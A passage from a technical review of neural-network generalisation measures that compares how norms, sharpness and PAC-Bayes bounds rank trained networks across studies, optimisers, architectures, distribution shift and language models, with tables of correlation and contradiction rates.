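The path norm's highest score, 0.934, comes from varying depth, and it makes up over 40% of the sum behind the path norm's controlled score. Without depth, the average over the other six settings is 0.21 for the path norm and 0.46 for magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness. The depth result may be specific to this architecture. Deeper networks usually had smaller generalisation gaps in this experiment, so the high score means that the path norm usually fell as depth increased. In Gonon and colleagues' pretrained residual networks, it rose with depth by many orders of magnitude.

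How a measure handles the number of layers can matter more than which norm it uses. A product of layer norms almost certainly grows with depth, so Jiang and colleagues also tried

L × (‖W₁‖_F² × … × ‖W_L‖_F²)^(1/L)

This is the smallest squared parameter norm that any rescaling of the layers can produce, so it corresponds to Ibayashi and colleagues' minimum sharpness. Taking the root doesn't change the order of networks with the same depth, but it changed the score for depth from −0.909 to 0.913. The controlled score rose from 0.117 to 0.378, close to that of the worst-case sharpness bound. The same change raised the score of the product of spectral norms from −0.482 to −0.223, but it stayed negative because the spectral norms also failed on the other settings.

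Dividing by the margin made little difference. The path norm's controlled score averaged 0.298 over the five repeats, compared with 0.275 when divided by the margin. Stopping every network at the same loss probably removes much of the growth in norms that the margin is meant to correct for.

### Removing the norm from the sharpness bound

The norm that Neyshabur and colleagues considered necessary alongside sharpness made almost no difference to how well the measures ranked these networks. Removing ‖w‖² from the worst-case bound, which leaves 1/α², changed the plain correlation from 0.400 to 0.399 and the controlled score from 0.398 to 0.406. With random noise, removing the norm lowered the controlled score from 0.360 to 0.346.

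This doesn't contradict the theory, which includes the norm because larger weights can make any network look flat. Networks that all stop at the same training loss can differ less in this way, so there is less for the norm to correct. Cheng and colleagues later found that suitably chosen pairs of sharpness and complexity measures explain generalisation well in many settings, so multiplying the two may not be the best way to combine them.

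Weight size was more useful for scaling perturbations, but only when measuring worst-case sharpness. Scaling each weight's perturbation to the weight's size raised the controlled score from 0.406 to 0.516 for worst-case sharpness, but lowered it from 0.346 to 0.315 for random noise.

The complete bound for magnitude-aware worst-case perturbations scored −0.059, although the perturbation size alone did well. The bound's penalty adds a term for every weight in the network. The bound had exactly the same scores as the number of weights for depth (−0.909) and width (−0.171), so it seems to have measured little more than network size when the architecture changed.

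Jiang and colleagues' rule of allowing 10% training error also avoids a problem in Kwon and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and adaptive sharpness. For each measure, Kwon and colleagues chose the radius from a list that gave the highest correlation with the gap. Both measures had this advantage, so the comparison is still informative, but the correlations are higher than one could expect when predicting an unknown gap.

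### The conditional-independence test

A measure can correlate with the gap because both respond to the same setting. To look for a more direct relationship, Jiang and colleagues adapted a method from causal inference. For each pair of networks, they recorded which had the higher value of the measure and which had the larger gap. They then chose up to two settings and calculated how much knowing one ordering reduces uncertainty about the other when the values of those settings are known for both networks. The reduction is expressed as a fraction of the uncertainty left once those values are known, so 0 means that the measure provides no further information about which gap is larger and 1 means that it determines the order completely. A measure's final score is the lowest result over all such choices of settings.

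| Measure | Conditional-independence score |
|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness | 0.054 |
| Spectral bound | 0.036 |
| Path norm | 0.024 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.022 |
| Parameter norm | 0.004 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | 0.001 |
| True gap with noise of two percentage points | 0.164 |
| True gap with noise of five percentage points | 0.050 |

The spectral bound does well here because the test ignores the direction of a relationship, so a measure whose predictions are consistently wrong scores as highly as if they were consistently right. A version of the bound that measures the distance from the initial weights scored 0.056, slightly more than magnitude-aware sharpness. Much of the spectral bound's information came from depth, since its score fell from about 0.22 to 0.08 once the depth of both networks was known.

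The test cannot establish that a measure causes good generalisation. It assumes that settings affect the gap only through some measurable property of the network, and it accounts for at most two of the seven settings at once, so the rest can still influence both the measure and the gap. Accounting for all seven would leave no variation to explain. *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel* (2022) reused the test with five settings and goes too far in describing it as capturing the causal relationship between a measure and generalisation.

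### SVHN and an earlier stopping point

Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis on SVHN, and on CIFAR-10 networks that stopped at a training loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01. The table gives the controlled scores, with the main experiment in the first column.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, loss 0.01 | SVHN | CIFAR-10, loss 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.256 |
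| Frobenius product with the root | 0.378 | 0.407 | 0.318 |
| Path norm | 0.311 | 0.294 | 0.345 |
| Parameter norm | 0.052 | 0.123 | 0.161 |
| Spectral bound | −0.434 | −0.329 | −0.307 |

The results on SVHN were similar to those on CIFAR-10. The plain correlations on SVHN were nearly equal, at 0.563 for the path norm and 0.568 for magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness. Depth had an especially strong effect on the generalisation gap in these networks, and both measures ordered networks of different depths almost perfectly. The controlled score is useful here because it shows that the two measures differ on the other settings, which the plain correlations do not show.

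Stopping training earlier, at a loss of 0.1, halved the score of magnitude-aware sharpness, and both the path norm and the Frobenius measure overtook it. The advantage of sharpness in the main experiment therefore applies to networks trained to a very low loss. Zhang and Louis's advice to compare networks at the same milestone is sensible, but the choice of milestone can also change which measure ranks first.

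### Judging a measure by its worst setting

A measure can do well on average and still always mispredict the effect of certain changes in training settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues therefore objected to Jiang and colleagues' averaging in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They argued that a theory of generalisation should hold under all the conditions it claims to cover, so its worst failure matters more than its average success.

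The experiments used a similar convolutional architecture and the same target loss of 0.01, but trained only with SGD with momentum, without dropout or weight decay. They covered all 1,000 combinations of five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training set sizes and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN), with ten random seeds for each. They compared 24 measures, all divided by training set size.

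A single change might be going from two blocks to three with everything else fixed. Ten networks before the change and ten after it make 100 pairs. The sign-error is the share of these pairs in which the measure and the gap move in opposite directions. It is 0 for a measure that is always right, 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a measure that is always wrong. The average sign-error over all changes corresponds to (1 − Ψ)/2, so Jiang and colleagues' best Ψ of 0.516 means an average error of about 0.24. Dziugaite and colleagues used the highest sign-error instead of the average.

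They also discounted differences that could be due to chance. A test set of 10,000 images gives only an estimate of the true error, so they gave less weight to pairs with similar gaps and ignored pairs too close to order reliably, which by their formula means gaps less than about two percentage points apart. If too few pairs remained for a particular change, they dropped that change from the analysis. Only 328 of the 4,000 changes in width remained, because width had so little effect on the gap. Jiang and colleagues did not filter out such pairs, so noise may partly explain their low scores for width.

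All 24 measures failed the worst-case test. Each had at least one change for which it predicted the wrong direction in every pair that counted. The test is severe, since a measure that fails on one change in a thousand gets the same result as one that fails on half of them. Someone choosing between networks may care more about the average, so Dziugaite and colleagues also examined how the errors were distributed for each setting.

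Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. Some measures based on the product of Frobenius norms rose instead, mainly in shallow, narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had already reported norm-based bounds that grow with more data.

When only the learning rate changed, norm-based measures did better than the others. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite when comparing the path norm, which scored 0.049 for this setting, with magnitude-aware sharpness, which scored 0.762. Their networks used three optimisers, and most of the networks used dropout, so the two studies tested the learning rate under quite different conditions.

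**Depth.** On CIFAR-10, no measure predicted the effect of changing depth much better than chance, even on average, although the path norm scored 0.934 for depth in Jiang and colleagues' study. On SVHN, the path norm correctly predicted the effect of every change in depth. The same norm can therefore look like a nearly perfect or a nearly useless predictor of the effect of depth, even in similar architectures. Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes sharpness was among the better measures, but while it did well between three and four blocks, it failed completely between four and five.

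**Width.** All the measures had a worst-case error close to 1, even after the removal of noisy comparisons.

Individual failures can also show where a measure stops working. On SVHN, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound made noticeable errors for only ten changes in depth, all involving very wide networks with low learning rates and the smallest training set, 6,250 images. It failed on 16 changes in width, all involving the shallowest networks, higher learning rates and fewer than 50,000 training images.

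The two studies agree that the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures of sharpness did well on average, while measures based on spectral norms did badly. The path norm and PAC-Bayes measures were also among the best when Dziugaite and colleagues used a single linear formula for each measure to predict the generalisation gap in all 1,000 combinations. Even in the worst case, many measures predicted the gap better than a constant guess, so they contain some information that holds across settings.

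Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Dziugaite and colleagues were not trying to identify causes. They explain that a norm can be useful without being a cause, using the example of a linear classifier that separates the training data with the largest possible margin. A valid bound on its error depends on the length of its weight vector, although changing that length after training would not change any prediction. The length results from how the training method and the data interact, so it can predict the error as long as nobody changes it separately.

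Neither study included residual networks. Dziugaite and colleagues left them out because it was unclear how many of the bounds applied to networks with skip connections. Gonon and colleagues later resolved this question for the path norm.

### Switching from SGD to Adam

In Jiang and colleagues' study, the score for the optimiser compares networks that differ only in the optimiser used to train them. It doesn't show whether a measure predicts generalisation among networks that all use the same optimiser. In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) found that this can depend on which optimiser is used. Louis, another member of the group, later carried out the fragility audit with Zhang.

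They simplified MNIST and CIFAR-10 to two-class tasks, separating digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 500 training images, and cars from cats with 5,000. They used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 40 units on both tasks, and also ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. To produce networks with different test accuracies, they added wrongly labelled images to the training set, much like Neyshabur and colleagues' confusion set. Every network still classified the original training images correctly.

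Zhang and colleagues measured sharpness with Keskar and colleagues' box measure at the first epoch with no training errors. With plain SGD, sharper networks tended to have lower test accuracy, but the relationship was loose. It no longer held on either task when they trained the small fully connected networks with Adam, or on MNIST with Entropy-SGD, a training method designed to find flat minima. Two measures computed from the Hessian, its largest eigenvalue and the product of its 50 largest eigenvalues, behaved the same way as the box measure on MNIST, so the choice of sharpness measure does not seem to explain the failure.

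The correlation held when Zhang and colleagues used the whole training set for every step of gradient descent, so randomness in the training steps does not explain it either. They did not find out why Adam had this effect. The change was smaller for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which suggests that its size depends on the architecture or the data.

Longer training also changed the sharpness values considerably for both SGD and Adam, but it had little effect on how well they correlated with test accuracy. One network reached zero training error after 140 epochs, and its sharpness then kept falling while its predictions stayed the same. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled its layers, sharpness jumped, then quickly fell again as training resumed. They concluded that rescaling had moved the weights to an unusual region that training would not normally reach.

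As an alternative, they used a Gaussian process to approximate the probability that a network with random weights would assign the same labels as the trained network to all the training and test images. The logarithm of this probability tracked test accuracy closely with every optimiser in the main comparison, including those for which sharpness failed. Unlike norms and sharpness, the calculation uses the test images, though not their correct labels.

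The study gives a reason to distrust sharpness results from a single optimiser, but it does not directly contradict Jiang and colleagues' best score. Zhang and colleagues say that the two measures are not directly comparable, because the box is only partly scaled to the weights. The two studies also varied generalisation in different ways. Jiang and colleagues avoided random labels because they considered them an artificial way to do this, while Zhang and colleagues used wrong labels because changing the optimiser or learning rate usually affects test accuracy much less.

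## Do the correlations survive pooling architectures, optimisers and datasets?

Jiang and colleagues changed one setting at a time, which tests whether a measure responds correctly to that setting. Choosing between finished networks often means comparing different architectures, optimisers or training sets at once. A measure that works within each kind of network can still fail in this comparison, because its typical value may differ between kinds for reasons unrelated to generalisation.

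### A trend that reverses when depths are mixed

*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) examined 96 VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 networks of another convolutional design trained on SVHN, all from a public contest on predicting generalisation. Martin and Mahoney divided the networks into groups of equal depth, within which the batch size, dropout rate and weight decay usually varied.

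Their norm-based measure is the average over layers of the logarithm of the squared spectral norm. It ranks networks in the same order as the L-th root of the product of the layers' spectral norms, where L is the number of layers, so it does not automatically grow with depth. According to the capacity bounds, a lower value should mean better generalisation.

Across all the SVHN networks, lower spectral norms accompanied higher test accuracy, as the theory predicts. Within the four depth groups, the trend disappeared or reversed, with Kendall's tau between the norm and test accuracy at 0.01, 0.36, 0.47 and 0.60. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, because the differences between the groups outweighed the trend within them. On CIFAR-10, higher spectral norms accompanied higher accuracy both in the pool and in all six groups, with values of tau from 0.41 to 0.73.

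The Frobenius norm behaved differently. On SVHN it was lower for more accurate networks in every group, while on CIFAR-10 the sign of its correlation with accuracy varied between groups. Some of these groups are very small. The settings listed for one SVHN group allow only six networks, so its correlations are uncertain.

Martin and Mahoney favour measures of the shape of a weight matrix's spectrum over measures of its scale. They fit a power law to the squared singular values of each layer and average the exponents across layers. A smaller exponent means a longer tail of large values. The average exponent's correlation with test accuracy had the expected sign in every group, but it also reversed when the SVHN groups were pooled. Multiplying the exponent by the logarithm of the spectral norm removed this reversal, but within the CIFAR-10 groups the combined measure correlated with test accuracy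 weakly and in the wrong direction, with an average tau of 0.11 in magnitude.

### Sixteen pairs of measures

In Jiang and colleagues' study, bounds that combined a norm and sharpness in a fixed formula ranked networks only moderately well, and removing the norm made little difference. Cheng and colleagues ask whether the fixed formula limited the bounds' performance. They keep sharpness and the norm as two separate numbers, and pair each of four sharpness measures with each of four norms.

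All the sharpness measures scale perturbations in proportion to the size of the weights. The trace and largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian describe very small perturbations, and the other two measures are large-scale versions of these. For the trace, Cheng and colleagues add normal noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of σ times the weight's size and σ = 0.5, then divide the average rise in loss by σ². For the largest eigenvalue, they search for the direction in which the loss rises most when they move the weights both forwards and backwards.

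Three of the norms are the parameter norm, the path norm and the spectral norm product, with a root that reduces the effect of depth on the last two. The fourth is the function norm, which depends only on the network's outputs. It uses a fixed set of reference images and subtracts from each score the average score for that image:

function norm = √(the sum over images and classes of (score − average score for the image)²)

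An image with scores of 3, 1 and 2 contributes 1² + (−1)² + 0² = 2. Subtracting the average is necessary because adding the same number to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Cheng and colleagues motivate the measure by moving the PAC-Bayes penalty from weights to outputs, which replaces the squared parameter norm with the squared function norm. This approximates a penalty, so it does not give the function norm its own generalisation bound.

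The first evaluation is a linear regression:

gap = β₀ + β₁ × sharpness + β₂ × norm + error

Cheng and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in the generalisation gap that the regression explains, and check that both β₁ and β₂ are positive. Because the true relationship may not be linear, they give more weight to a second test that uses only how the networks rank. If one network is both flatter and lower in norm than another, it should have the smaller gap. The contradiction rate is the share of such pairs in which the flatter, lower-norm network has the larger gap.

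Four invented networks show how this works:

| Network | Sharpness | Norm | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 0.3 |

Network A is lower than B and D on both measures, and C is lower than D on both. The other three pairs do not count because in each, one network is flatter and the other has the lower norm. A has a smaller generalisation gap than B and D, as expected, but C has a larger gap than D. One of the three eligible pairs therefore contradicts the prediction, a rate of 33%.

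For each combination of architecture, optimiser and dataset, Cheng and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept the networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. This left 24 to 58 networks per combination. Since several settings varied together, a low contradiction rate does not show that a pair of measures responds correctly to each setting.

### Small and large perturbations

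The size of the perturbation mattered much more than the choice between trace and eigenvalue. The table gives contradiction rates for the trace. The vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the WideResNets were trained on CIFAR-100, and the rest were trained on CIFAR-10. AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step.

| Networks | Parameter norm, small scale | Parameter norm, large scale | Function norm, small scale | Function norm, large scale |
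|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, SGD | 13.4% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 2.8% |
| WideResNet, SGD | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation, SGD | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation, SGD | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation, SGD | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| ResNet18, AdamW | 28.9% | 10.1% | 44.1% | 3.6% |
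| Vision transformer, AdamW | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |

For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, the parameter norm and the ordinary trace predicted the order no better than chance. With the large perturbation, the contradiction rate fell from 49.5% to 3.4%, and R² rose from 0.21 to 0.68. Cheng and colleagues used the same large scale for every network in these comparisons, whereas Kwon and colleagues had chosen each measure's radius by how well the measure correlated with the generalisation gap.

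The function norm was less sensitive to the scale of the sharpness measure with SGD, but with AdamW it also needed the large perturbation. For a vision transformer without layer normalisation, however, the large perturbation raised the contradiction rate with the parameter norm from 24.5% to 39.5%.

A classifier with a single positive weight shows how changing the scale can reverse a ranking. If the weight gives the correct class a lead of z on a training example, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), and the curvature multiplied by the squared weight is about z²e^(−z). Raising the lead from 10 to 20 lowers this value from 0.0045 to 0.0000008, because the loss is almost flat where the classifier is very confident. But noise with a standard deviation of half the weight occasionally changes the weight's sign, and the more confident classifier then incurs a larger loss. The average rise in loss under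 this noise is therefore about 0.06 at a lead of 10 and 0.09 at a lead of 20.

More confident networks can also have a larger loss gap without making more errors. Suppose a two-class network scores its chosen class 5 higher than the other on every image, classifies all the training images correctly and gets 10% of the test images wrong. Its training loss is 0.0067, and its loss gap is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Doubling every score doubles both the function norm and the loss gap, which rises to 1, but leaves the error rate at 10%.

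This effect may account for part of the success of large-scale sharpness and the function norm. Cheng and colleagues define the generalisation gap as a difference in loss and include any network with a training loss below 0.01, regardless of its confidence. Jiang and colleagues stopped all their networks at nearly the same loss and compared error rates. A measure that does well in Cheng and colleagues' study may be partly predicting overconfidence, and may not predict test errors equally well.

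### Pooling the networks

Cheng and colleagues also combined these collections into four pools. The first contains 152 ResNet18 and VGG13 networks trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, each architecture with and without batch normalisation. The second adds the same architectures trained with AdamW, for 309 networks in total. The third combines ResNet18 and VGG13 on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet on CIFAR-100, all trained with SGD and batch normalisation. The fourth contains the first pool and both kinds of WideResNet.

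The contradiction rates below all use the large-scale trace.

| Norm | Four architectures | Four architectures, two optimisers | Three architectures, two datasets | Six architectures, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function norm | 2.1% | 6.6% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Parameter norm | 29.9% | 27.0% | 9.2% | 30.7% |
| Path norm | 36.8% | 25.8% | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| Spectral norm product | 28.2% | 19.6% | 14.8% | 32.7% |

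In the first pool, the parameter norm's contradiction rate was 29.9%, compared with at most 6% within each of the four architectures. The function norm performed almost as well in the pool as within single architectures. Its values are comparable between architectures because it measures scores on the same images, whereas the size of a weight means something different in each architecture. This supports the view behind Zhang and Louis's fragility audit that measures of the learned function are steadier than measures of the network's weights.

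Mixing architectures and datasets does not always make the parameter norm unreliable. In the third pool, its contradiction rate was 9.2%, even though the networks had learned two different tasks. The three pools with rates near 30% all mix networks with and without batch normalisation. That mixture seems to raise the rate more than the change from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 does, probably because batch normalisation changes how the size of the weights relates to the function the network computes.

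Measures with a low contradiction rate in a pool can still predict the gap poorly in a single linear regression. In the pool with two optimisers, the function norm and large-scale trace had a contradiction rate of 6.6%, but the regression explained only 32% of the variation in the gap. Replacing the function norm with the path norm raised this to 61%, but the contradiction rate was almost four times as high.

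### What each measure achieves alone

For a single measure, the contradiction rate covers all pairs. Without ties, it equals (1 − τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau, so a rate of 12% corresponds to a τ of 0.76. All the networks in this table were trained with SGD.

| Networks | Function norm | Parameter norm | Path norm | Large-scale trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 25.7% | 14.0% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
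| VGG13 | 24.1% | 18.2% | 16.6% | 21.2% |
| WideResNet | 10.9% | 11.2% | 10.5% | 5.8% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation | 16.2% | 36.4% | 39.1% | 19.1% |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation | 13.1% | 46.7% | 49.2% | 17.5% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 29.1% | 41.9% | 44.0% | 46.3% |
| Pool of four architectures | 12.0% | 39.4% | 47.2% | 36.1% |

With batch normalisation, the path norm was the best of the four measures for ResNet18 and VGG13. Without batch normalisation, it was of little use, and in the pool of four architectures it did barely better than chance. The ordinary small-scale trace did worse than chance in five of the six SGD collections.

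Under AdamW, the parameter norm and the path norm had contradiction rates between 14.9% and 17.8% for ResNet18 and VGG13 without batch normalisation, so removing batch normalisation does not always make these norms fail. The spectral norm product was close to useless for ResNet18 under SGD, with a rate of 48.7%, but its rate under AdamW was 18.5%.

One cannot compare these rates directly with the rates for pairs of measures, because a pair makes no prediction when its two measures disagree. The single-measure rates reveal how often this happens. If the two measures have contradiction rates e₁ and e₂ alone and r together, and there are no ties, then the share of network pairs on which they agree is

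k = (1 − e₁ − e₂) / (1 − 2r)

Both measures are wrong on a share rk of the pairs, and exactly one is wrong on a share 1 − k, so their individual error rates sum to 2rk + 1 − k.

In the pool of four architectures, the function norm and large-scale trace agree on about 54% of the pairs. When they agree, they are wrong 2.1% of the time, but together they provide no prediction for the other 46%. The function norm alone provides a prediction for every pair and is right 88% of the time. The 3.4% error rate for ResNet18 without batch normalisation covers about 48% of the pairs.

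The parameter norm still adds information to sharpness. For VGG13 without batch normalisation, large-scale sharpness alone has a contradiction rate of 17.5%, and the norm alone has a rate of 46.7%. Pairing them lowers the rate to 3.0%, but keeps only about 38% of the comparisons. If the norm were no more informative than independent coin tosses, pairing would discard half of the comparisons at random and leave the rate at 17.5%, so the norm helps to identify the comparisons in which sharpness is reliable. In the regression for the same networks, the norm has a negative coefficient, meaning that at a given sharpness a larger norm went with a smaller generalisation gap, contrary to the capacity argument.

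The parameter norm does best for networks with batch normalisation trained using SGD with weight decay. For WideResNet, pairing it with the large-scale eigenvalue gives a contradiction rate of 2.3% and an R² of 0.95. The function norm gives 1.8% and 0.92, so the parameter norm, though the simplest, performs almost as well here. The balancing effect of weight decay may explain this.

No pair does well for WideResNet without batch normalisation. The lowest contradiction rate among the 16 pairs is 27.7%, only slightly below the 29.1% for the function norm alone. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements of sharpness and complexity would explain these networks or whether some other property is involved.

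### Adaptive sharpness across training recipes

Andriushchenko and colleagues pooled networks trained with different recipes, but only when the networks shared an architecture and training images, because changing either one changes the loss surface that sharpness describes. Their main measure is worst-case adaptive sharpness, in which every weight may change by up to a fixed fraction of its size.

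Adaptive sharpness still depends on the overall size of the scores, as the classifier with one weight shows. Andriushchenko and colleagues removed this dependence in another version, which first divides each image's scores by their standard deviation across classes. That standard deviation is proportional to the image's contribution to the function norm before squaring, so this version removes the quantity that predicted generalisation so well in Cheng and colleagues' pools.

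The experiment used 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, with and without data augmentation, and with and without mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Some runs also used SAM, a training method that favours flat minima. The analysis included only networks with a training error of at most 1%.

Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharper networks clearly tended to have higher test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was only 0.30 with one treatment of the scores and −0.36 with the other. A network trained with augmentation could be sharper than one trained without it and still make fewer errors. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) similarly reports that weight decay, data augmentation and SAM often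 led to sharper minima, which could coincide with better generalisation.

For the vision transformers, the correlation was weak even within groups, and the overall tau without normalised scores was −0.68. Cheng and colleagues' result for transformers on CIFAR-100 was similar. The small-scale trace and the gap ranked 84.8% of pairs in opposite orders, a tau of about −0.70. For the large-scale trace, the figure was only 26.6%, a tau of 0.47. Perturbation size could therefore partly explain the negative correlation, although Andriushchenko and colleagues reached similar conclusions at the other radii they tried. The two studies also used different kinds of perturbation, and small changes to millions of weights in the worst direction can raise the loss far more than random noise of the same size.

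Adaptive sharpness correlated more strongly with the learning rate than with test error. Higher learning rates led to flatter networks, especially when augmentation and mixup were held fixed. When higher learning rates also improve generalisation, as they often do for ResNets trained from scratch, sharpness looks like a good predictor. Batch size, momentum and weight decay can affect the noise in SGD in much the same way, so a study that varies all of them may be testing the same trend several times.

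Pretrained vision transformers gave no better results. The 56 transformers were trained on ImageNet and had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Sharpness computed with normalised scores separated the networks trained with dropout or a related technique from the rest, but this division did not match the differences in test error. Without normalised scores, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error.

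Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied distribution shift, in which the test images differ systematically from the training images. They used 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, and all but one had been trained further on ImageNet with varying settings. Sharpness did not identify the most accurate networks on ordinary ImageNet images, but sharper networks consistently made fewer errors on artistic renditions, sketches and unusually difficult photographs.

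The learning rate may explain why sharpness and good performance occur together. A small learning rate changes the pretrained model less, so the model keeps more of what it learned from its much larger original dataset, which helps it on unfamiliar images. A small learning rate also leaves the model in a sharper region. Sharpness and good performance can therefore be correlated even if neither affects the other.

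A diagonal linear network, in which each coefficient is the product of two weights, shows why no version of adaptive sharpness can be right for every dataset. For uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, different scalings of the perturbation give the following values, up to constant factors:

| Version of adaptive sharpness | Coefficients 4, 0, 0, 0 | Coefficients 2, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average case, noise scaled to balance each pair of weights | 4 | 8 |
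| Average case, noise proportional to each weight | 16 | 16 |
| Worst case, balanced scaling | 4 | 2 |

The first version equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, so it is lower for the network that uses one input. The last version equals the largest coefficient and is lower for the network that uses all four, while the middle one is the same for both. Rescaling changes none of the three. Which version predicts test error depends on whether one input or many determine the correct answer. When Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 diagonal networks on data in which 90% of the true coefficients were zero, the first version had a tau of about 0.8 with test loss.

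### Corrupted and perturbed images

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, February 2026) reports a more favourable benchmark result for sharpness under distribution shift. The researchers trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on two altered versions of its test images, with the classes unchanged. One version has common corruptions and the other has sequences of small perturbations. The gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images.

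Nakai and colleagues changed one setting at a time, following Jiang and colleagues. Many sharpness measures correlated positively with the generalisation gap on both ordinary and altered images. Measures based on norms and margins gave mixed results. Other measures, including some based on gradients, predicted the gap better on altered images than on ordinary ones, so a ranking of measures on ordinary test data may not hold on altered images.

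As in the earlier controlled studies, the results depended on which setting changed. For one of the three architectures, many measures ranked networks with different learning rates no better than chance, but did much better when only the weight decay varied.

The benchmark then used each measure to choose a network from a set of candidates. The score, normalised regret, is 0 if the chosen network has the smallest gap in the set and 1 if it has the largest. If the gaps range from 20% to 40% and the chosen network has a gap of 23%, the regret is 0.15. The results are averages over 26 sets.

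| Selection by | Mean normalised regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097 to 0.196 |
| Accuracy on ordinary validation images | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.122 to 0.275 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |

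Sharpness was clearly better than choosing at random. Its advantage over validation accuracy was small, and the intervals overlapped widely. Nakai and colleagues warn that they did not set the training-loss limit for these comparisons in advance, and that the network with the smallest gap is not always the most accurate.

These results do not directly contradict the negative correlations for CLIP. Nakai and colleagues trained small convolutional networks from scratch, so there were no pretrained features for a high learning rate to damage. Corrupted photographs are also closer to the training data than sketches are. But sharpness did not reliably predict errors on corrupted images for the networks that Andriushchenko and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, so the benchmark's positive result may depend on the training recipes it included.

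### Language models

Controlled tests on current language models are missing. The closest is an older study of small translation models, *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022), which trained 360 transformers to translate from German to English. It varied the number of training sentences, the learning rate, and the width or depth, and analysed the effect of each setting separately. It measured quality by BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, and defined the generalisation gap as training BLEU minus test BLEU.

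Norm-based measures generally tracked the gap between training and test performance, but they often ranked the models in the reverse order of test quality. This can happen because language models usually do not fit their training data completely. Suppose one model scores 40 on training sentences and 30 on test sentences, while another scores 25 and 22. The first translates better, even though its gap is 10 and the second's is 3. PAC-Bayes measures, including versions of sharpness, also predicted the gap well but did not reliably predict test quality. Yang, Martin, Mahoney and colleagues predicted quality better from the shape of the weight spectra.

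Andriushchenko and colleagues included one language model, BERT, in their study of adaptive sharpness. They compared 50 copies trained with different random seeds to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of deliberately misleading sentences, the error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation between sharpness and error was at most 0.04 in all the tests. Because every training setting was fixed, the comparison can't show whether sharpness responds correctly when a setting changes.

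Work from 2025 and 2026 focuses on fine-tuning, which means further training a pretrained model on a narrower task. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely discussed the correlation between sharpness and generalisation for LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses the average rise in loss under random noise as one of several inputs to predict how fine-tuning will turn out. It reports that lower values accompany better results, but it does not isolate sharpness from the training settings.

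*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to testing this. When the learning rate and batch size varied, the Hessian trace added nothing to the loss as a predictor of performance on the fine-tuning task. It was more informative about how well a model kept its general abilities. Across eight models, trained on four datasets with either AdamW or the newer optimiser Muon, the trace had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the score on an instruction-following test, so flatter models tended to score higher. With only eight models, this correlation just misses significance at the 5% level. Muon also produced the flatter and higher-scoring model on all four datasets, so the correlation may reflect the optimiser rather than sharpness.

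## Does lowering the norm or the sharpness improve generalisation?

To test whether a low norm or low sharpness makes a network generalise, researchers intervene during training. They add a penalty, change the learning rate or use an optimiser that favours flat minima, then check whether test performance changes with the norm or the sharpness. Correlations across trained networks can't establish that either one causes better generalisation. Rescaling the weights of a trained ReLU network doesn't help either, because it changes the parameter norm and the raw sharpness but leaves every prediction the same.

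### Penalties and predictors

Penalising a quantity in the training loss can produce better networks even if that quantity does not reliably rank trained networks by their generalisation gap, and a quantity that does rank them reliably may not be a useful penalty. For example, weight decay penalises the squared parameter norm and often improves test accuracy, yet the parameter norm ranked networks hardly better than chance in Jiang and colleagues' controlled comparison.

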